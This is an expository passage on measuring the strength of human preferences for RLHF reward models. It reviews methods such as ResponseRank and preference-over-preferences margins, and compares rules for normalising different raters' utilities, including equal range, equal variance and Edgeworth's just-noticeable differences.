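4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The probability comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The model fills the ranking from the top down, and each remaining comparison's chance of taking the next place is proportional to e^gap. Suppose Ana makes one fast choice and one slow one. If the reward model gives the fast one a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the observed ranking has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers this to 0.22. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards larger gaps for faster choices.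 The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps positive. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Sorting by rater is sensible because a fast reader would otherwise appear to have strong preferences about everything. But it also means the method can't be used to compare the strength of different people's preferences. If Ana takes ten seconds and Ben takes thirty, the method doesn't show which of them cares more. The paper treats signals such as response time as reliable within a group but misleading across groups.

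*ResponseRank* also introduces a measure of how well a model learns strength, the Pearson distance correlation. This is the correlation, across many pairs of responses, between the true and predicted sizes of their utility differences, ignoring which response is better. A value of 1 means that the predicted sizes are an exact increasing linear function of the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The measure is a much better test of strength than accuracy is. But multiplying all of a model's scores by ten doesn't change the correlation, so separate models fitted to Ana and Ben could both score 1 even if Ben's scale was ten times too large relative to Ana's.

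Calculating the correlation exactly requires knowing the true utilities, so the main tests used artificial data. The simulated raters worked at different speeds, and their response times came from several models of choice, including drift-diffusion. *ResponseRank* needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the best results of ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Shuffling the response times lowered performance, which shows that the times themselves were helping. Putting all the raters into one group removed most of the advantage.

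The results differed on real data. The paper tried three signals of strength on the MultiPref judgments described earlier, which came from 227 crowdworkers.

| Signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Response time | Performed poorly |
| The rater's own label, slight or clear | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| How many of the four raters agreed | 3.0 points higher |

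Response times may have failed to measure preference strength because the crowdworkers also had to answer other questions and justify their choices, so the recorded times included more than the decision. Response times from a simpler task might work better.

Agreement among the four raters was the most useful signal, but it doesn't measure how strongly any of them feels, since all four can agree about something trivial. A signal can therefore make a reward model much more accurate and still be a poor guide to a preference-utilitarian sum.

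### Asking which of two preferences is stronger

Raters could also compare strengths directly. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a rater two pairs of responses and asking which preference is stronger. If Ana prefers A to B and C to D, and says that the first preference is stronger, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

The pairs can come from different prompts, so Ana can say that getting the right drug dose matters more to her than getting the better rhyme. She doesn't have to decide what "significantly better" means or how many dollars the right dose is worth.

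Each answer gives only an order, but many answers together can reveal the relative sizes of one person's preferences. Suppose Ana prefers A to B and B to C, and we set her utility at 1 for A and 0 for C. If she prefers B to C more strongly than A to B, her utility for B must be above 0.5. Suppose she also places another response, D, exactly halfway between B and C. If she prefers A to B more strongly than D to C, her utility for B must be below 0.67. More comparisons would narrow the range further. *ResponseRank* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of differences determines a person's utilities up to a multiplier and a constant.

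Chittepu and colleagues put these answers into a margin loss. If Δ₁ is the reward gap for the stronger preference and Δ₂ the gap for the weaker one, then

penalty = −log σ(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

The weaker preference's gap, Δ₂, replaces the fixed margin in Meta's loss, so the developer doesn't have to choose any numbers for the labels. Training treats Δ₂ as a constant when it adjusts the model, because it could otherwise reduce the penalty by reversing the weaker preference.

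The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored the responses. Chittepu and colleagues used the differences between those scores to work out which preference in each comparison was stronger. They paired preferences at random in one version and matched every preference with two weaker ones in the other. The table gives results for a model with about 3 billion parameters. The correlation is between the model's reward gaps and the score differences. UltraRM, a separate reward model, compared each model's responses with those from ordinary DPO.

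| Training method | Accuracy on test pairs | Correlation with score differences | RewardBench | UltraRM win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | – |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Weight equal to the score difference | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Stronger or weaker, random pairing | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% |
| Stronger or weaker, matched pairing | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% |

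With random pairing, the method did slightly better than a margin loss that had access to the scores, except on accuracy. The matched version's 80 percent accuracy probably comes from how the method selects pairs, because it rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the stronger-or-weaker labels with random ones. Random labels reduced the win rates and correlations of both versions, however, which suggests that real information about strength contributed to those results.

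In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 judged which of two preferences was stronger, using 5,000 of the original pairs. Excluding ties, its judgments matched the order of the score differences 75.4 percent of the time. The model trained on these judgments won 62.2 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the model trained with the margin loss won 56.9 percent. The methods performed about equally on RewardBench.

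None of these strength comparisons came from human raters. Chittepu and colleagues motivate their format with other research, which found that people answer more reliably when they compare items than when they score them. But comparing two preferences means reading four responses and often two prompts, and these experiments don't show how consistently people would do it.

Even perfect answers would only rank each person's own preferences by strength, and we still couldn't convert between Ana's units and Ben's. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 3, as in the earlier examples, both sides of every comparison he makes are multiplied by 3, so his answers stay the same however many pairs we ask about. But the sum of his preferences and Ana's can change sign.

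Only a label that compared one of Ana's preferences with one of Ben's could connect the two scales. An example is "Ana wants the right dose more than Ben wants the better rhyme." Someone would have to judge this by imagining both positions, as Harsanyi did with his concert ticket, and a different judge might give a different answer.

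## Rules for putting different raters on one scale

Even if nobody can judge directly whether Ana wants the right dose more than Ben wants the better rhyme, we can set how many of Ben's units count as one of Ana's by normalisation, which means rescaling each person's numbers by a common rule. We write u(x) for a person's utility for option x. Three such rules have serious defenders.

| Rule | Rescaled utility of x |
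|---|---|
| Equal range | (u(x) − u(worst option)) / (u(best option) − u(worst option)) |
| Equal variance | (u(x) − average utility) / standard deviation |
| Just-noticeable differences | u(x) / smallest difference the person can notice |

We then add up everyone's rescaled utilities. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 3 triples the top and bottom of each fraction, so his rescaled numbers stay the same. Each rule therefore gives a definite ranking, which labels, bids and response times did not. But different rules can give different rankings, as they do for these four options.

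| Option | Ana | Ben | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| b | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column doesn't subtract the averages, because doing so would change every total by the same amount. Ana's and Ben's numbers both have a range of 10, so the equal-range rule divides both sets by 10 and selects b. Three of Ana's four numbers are close together, so her standard deviation is 4.21, compared with 5 for Ben. The equal-variance rule therefore gives her units more weight and selects a.

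### The case for equal range

Economists call the sum of utilities under equal range "relative utilitarianism", a name from Dhillon and Mertens's *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). Dhillon and Mertens start from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no acceptable way of combining preferences can meet all the theorem's conditions. They weaken the conditions, mainly by letting the group's ranking depend on strength of preference, and prove that only equal range meets the weaker set.

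Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof using similar conditions on the exchange rate between Ana and Ben. The rate must depend only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, and it must treat people symmetrically. It must also stay the same if they change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some gamble among the other options. Börgers and Choo present these as conditions that a planner's choices might meet, and leave open whether those choices should meet them.

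In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) defend giving everyone's rescaled utilities equal weight on explicitly moral grounds. They measure utility with gambles. If Ben is indifferent between an option and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of his best outcome and a 30 percent chance of his worst, the option's utility for him is 0.7. If Ana and Ben prefer opposite options, their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, Karni and Weymark hold that the two options are equally good. Together with Harsanyi's conditions on choice under risk, this principle implies equal weights. They acknowledge that the measure treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't, and they follow Robbins in defending equal treatment as an ethical principle.

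### Equal variance and equal say

Sen doubted that equal range was uniquely fair. He pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. In the example, a beats b under that rule by 0.91 to 0.59.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) think we can choose between such rules by asking which gives everyone an equal say. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but believe their arguments also apply to groups of people.

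One argument for equal variance starts from the fact that someone who rates all options the same has no influence on the choice. We can therefore measure a person's influence by how far their ratings are from the nearest flat set of ratings. If we treat the ratings as coordinates and use ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation. Under equal range, Ana's ratings (1, 0.1, 0, 0) are 0.84 from the nearest flat set and Ben's (0, 1, 1, 0) are 1 away, so Ben has more influence. Equal variance makes the distances equal. But if we measure distance by the largest gap in any single rating, the same argument supports equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

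Their other argument borrows from the study of voting power. Suppose we give one person in a group slightly more weight and know nothing about the others. They prove that equal variance is the only rule under which the expected benefit to that person, measured in the rule's own units, is the same whoever the person is. If we count only the chance of changing the outcome, and not how much the change matters to the person, the argument instead supports equalising the average difference between two options.

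Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also object that equal range gives too much influence to a view that puts almost everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range treats a lie under the second theory as being as bad as ten billion lives of agony under the first. By that rule, Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Similarly, a rater who scored every response either 1 or 10 would have more influence under equal range than one who used the whole scale.

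### Options that nobody would choose

Adding an option e, worth 0 to Ana and −10 to Ben, switches the choice under equal range from b to a. Nobody would choose e, since Ben likes every other option more and Ana likes every other option at least as much. But e doubles Ben's range, so his preference for b over a counts for 0.5 instead of 1. The totals become 1.5 for a and 1.1 for b.

Equal variance still selects a, but irrelevant options can change its choice too. Suppose we leave out e and list a twice, perhaps because two responses have the same wording. Ana's standard deviation rises to 4.75 and Ben's falls to 4.90, so b wins by 2.25 to 2.11. Duplicates have no effect under equal range, because they don't change anyone's best or worst option.

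Arrow raised the problem of added options in 1951, as Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism*. Dhillon and Mertens respond by quoting an argument that comparisons of preference strength have to draw on other options.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising across all the choices a person might face, rather than within each choice. When a choice has only two options, normalising within it gives every preference the same strength, so a developer who normalised each pair of responses separately would lose all the information in the strength labels. The rule would also become a majority vote, which can produce cycles. If three people rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Normalising across all choices avoids both problems but is harder, because we rarely know where an option falls among everything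 a person might have to choose between.

People can also manipulate these rules. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same research, the only normalisations unaffected by lying or by irrelevant options either let one person decide everything or sometimes select an outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. In the original example, Ben can make b win under equal variance by reporting 5 for both c and d, instead of his true 10 and 0. This lowers his standard deviation to 3.54, and b wins 3.07 to 2.38.

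### Counting just-noticeable differences

Adding an option doesn't change the unit if the unit depends only on how finely a person can tell options apart. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed such a unit in 1881, writing that the smallest perceivable increases in pleasure are "equateable" for everybody. His model gave each person their own capacity for pleasure, as *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) explains. If Ana can distinguish 100 levels between her worst and best outcomes and Ben only 20, moving from worst to best counts five times as much for her as for him, whereas under equal range it would count the same for both.

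According to *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016), psychologists usually define a just-noticeable difference as one that a person identifies correctly 75 percent of the time. If this threshold is 1 for both Ana and Ben in the example, b wins by 11 to 10. If Ben's threshold is 2 instead, a wins by 10 to 6. Adding option e changes neither result.

Ng (1975) turned Edgeworth's idea into a formal argument in *Bentham or Bergson?*, and Ng and Singer (1990) defend it in *An argument for utilitarianism*. They assume that one outcome is better than another if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. For two people, the argument goes roughly as follows.

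1. Give Ana a gain just above her threshold, and Ben a loss just below his. Ana prefers the change and Ben can't notice it, so the change is an improvement.
2. By the same reasoning, a gain just above Ben's threshold outweighs a loss just below Ana's.
3. Both can be true, however close the changes are to the thresholds, only if one noticeable difference for Ana is worth exactly one for Ben.
4. By repeating the exchange, we can trade larger gains and losses at the same rate.

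The argument assumes that a gain Ana can barely notice outweighs a loss just too small for Ben to notice. Someone who thinks each of Ben's noticeable differences matters more than each of Ana's would reject this assumption at step 1.

Argenziano and Gilboa reach a similar result from a different condition. Their condition is that society should prefer a change affecting only one person exactly when that person notices an improvement. They prove that society must then divide each person's utility by that person's threshold for noticing a change, and add up the results. The condition already assumes that a barely noticeable change has the same social importance for everybody, so it is stronger than it seems.

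They defend the rule with the case of two professors, Frank and Ted, who both want the parking space nearest their department. They would have to climb three stairs to get in from any other space. Ted hardly notices the stairs, but Frank uses a wheelchair. The nearby space therefore makes many more noticeable differences for Frank, and the rule gives it to him, as most people would. The example supports the rule when small thresholds go with large stakes. It doesn't cover someone who perceives small differences easily but doesn't care much about them.

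### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) uses equal range to argue against the idea that a person is well off to the extent that the world matches their preferences.

1. If well-being is preference satisfaction, a person's utility for an outcome shows only where the outcome falls in that person's ranking.
2. An outcome at the bottom of the ranking satisfies none of the person's preferences, and one at the top satisfies them completely.
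3. So everyone at the bottom of their own ranking is equally badly off, and everyone at the top is equally well off.
4. Equal range is therefore the only correct way to compare the positions in between.
5. Equal range gives morally unacceptable comparisons.
6. An account of well-being has to allow acceptable comparisons, so well-being isn't preference satisfaction.

Hausman supports step 3 by imagining that one person's preferences change to match another's. Suppose Ana is at the bottom of her ranking, then takes on Ben's preferences and is at the bottom of that ranking too. The world satisfies none of her preferences before or after the change, so her well-being stays the same. She is now exactly as badly off as Ben would be at the bottom of his ranking, so she must have been just as badly off before the change.

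Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, so adding option e to a list doesn't change Ben's scale if he had already thought of e. But the scale depends on imagination, which causes the problem in step 5. Suppose Ana's life is at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she then imagines a life worth 20. Her position falls from 0.8 to 0.4, although nothing in her life has changed. People therefore seem worse off if they are good at imagining bliss, and better off if they are good at imagining misery. The method also requires preferences with a top and a bottom. If Ana can always imagine something better, the equal-range rule can't place her life on the scale.

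Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, argues that Hausman's case for equal range fails. She adds that if the requirement in step 6 is correct, it can also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject step 4 because other rules, including equal variance, also put people on a common scale. This answer is incomplete because Hausman argues from what it means to satisfy a preference fully or not at all. A more direct reply is to deny step 1. If strength of preference is a basic fact about people, as Greaves and Lederman suggest, all of Ana's preferences could be stronger than Ben's, and completely satisfying hers would achieve more than completely satisfying his.

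### Equal influence without equal welfare

We can also defend normalisation without claiming that it measures well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three things someone might mean by equalising people's ranges. They might believe that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and everyone's worst outcomes equally bad. They might instead think that ranges differ but that treating them as equal is fair, for instance to stop a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. Or they might think that no true comparison exists, and want a common scale so that people can reach an equitable agreement.

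Hausman's objection applies only to the belief that the ranges really are equal. An election gives everyone one vote without implying that everyone cares equally about the result, and a developer could likewise normalise raters' numbers to give them equal say. But if some raters do care more, the total is not a preference-utilitarian sum, which should give their preferences more weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories truly compare.

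Equal range can be challenged even as a principle of fairness. In an example Fleurbaey and Zuber cite from Luce and Raiffa, a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar. The best outcome for each is winning the dollar and the worst is getting nothing, so equal range counts the dollar equally for both. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose setting the scales so that a small increase in consumption at the poverty line is worth the same to everyone. This is another moral stipulation of the kind List described, with the poverty line as the agreed reference point.

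### Rescaling each rater's numbers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum apply a version of equal variance to raters by recommending dividing each rater's stated bids by that rater's standard deviation. They justify this with their proof that the overall scale of one person's values is arbitrary, but that proof doesn't cover adding up different people's values.

They acknowledge that combining raters could introduce normalisation errors, but are reassured that the distribution of rescaled bids has one peak and thin tails. This check is weak, because the division gives every rater's bids the same spread, however much the raters differed before.

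Suppose Ana reports strengths of 5, 10 and 15 on three pairs of responses, and Ben reports 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three others. Dividing each rater's strengths by their standard deviation turns both sets into 1.22, 2.45 and 3.67. Like the survey corrections for scale use, this helps if Ana merely uses larger numbers, but not if she cares more. It can also go wrong when the two raters have the same temperament and use numbers in the same way. If Ana judged answers about drug doses and Ben judged birthday rhymes, the division makes Ben's strongest preference about a rhyme count as much as Ana's strongest preference about a dose.

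Developers can reduce the effect of which prompts each rater sees by drawing them at random from the same pool, or by calculating each rater's standard deviation from prompts that everyone has judged.

Strength labels also need different treatment from scores for single responses, because each label records a difference between two responses. Subtracting a person's average from their scores for single responses is harmless, because the differences between scores stay the same. But suppose Ben's labels for three pairs are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each recording how much he prefers A to B. Subtracting his average of 1 gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which reverses the first preference and erases the second. A developer who wants equal variance across raters should therefore divide each rater's labels by their standard deviation without first subtracting the average.

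Equal range also underweights each preference from raters who judge more pairs, because a larger sample usually includes more extreme values. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 judgments and 6.5 for 1,000. Equal range would therefore give a preference from a rater who judged 1,000 pairs less than half the weight of the same preference from a rater who judged 10.

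### More weight for consistent raters

A developer who fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater and adds up the results is using Edgeworth's rule, perhaps without realising it. The model measures reward differences in units of each rater's choice noise, and a just-noticeable difference is a fixed multiple of that noise. If it is defined as the gap at which a rater picks the better option 75 percent of the time, it equals about 1.1 for every rater.

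Adding up rewards fitted with the same noise scale for every rater gives more weight to raters who choose consistently. Suppose we somehow knew that Ana prefers A by 2 and Ben prefers B by 3, in the same unit of utility. Ana's noise scale is 1 and Ben's is 2, so she picks A 88 percent of the time and he picks B 82 percent of the time. A model that assumes a noise scale of 1 for both fits reward gaps of 2 in favour of A for Ana and 1.5 in favour of B for Ben. The fitted rewards favour A by 0.5 in total, although the preference-utilitarian sum of their actual utilities favours B by 1.

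Training one reward model on all their choices doesn't solve the problem. If Ana and Ben each judge the pair 100 times, A wins about 106 of the 200 comparisons and B about 94, so the model again scores A higher.

Ben might choose less consistently because he is tired, in a hurry or reading in his second language, and none of these makes the outcome matter less to him. Better tools can also change how much weight a person's preferences get. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that someone who can't taste a small difference in how much sugar is in her coffee could detect it with a kitchen scale. If we counted differences she could detect with the scale, her preference for less sugar would get more weight, though she cares about sugar no more than before. They avoid this by counting only differences people can perceive without instruments. But raters often look things up, and a developer who gave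 only some of them a fact-checking tool could increase those raters' influence by making their choices more consistent.
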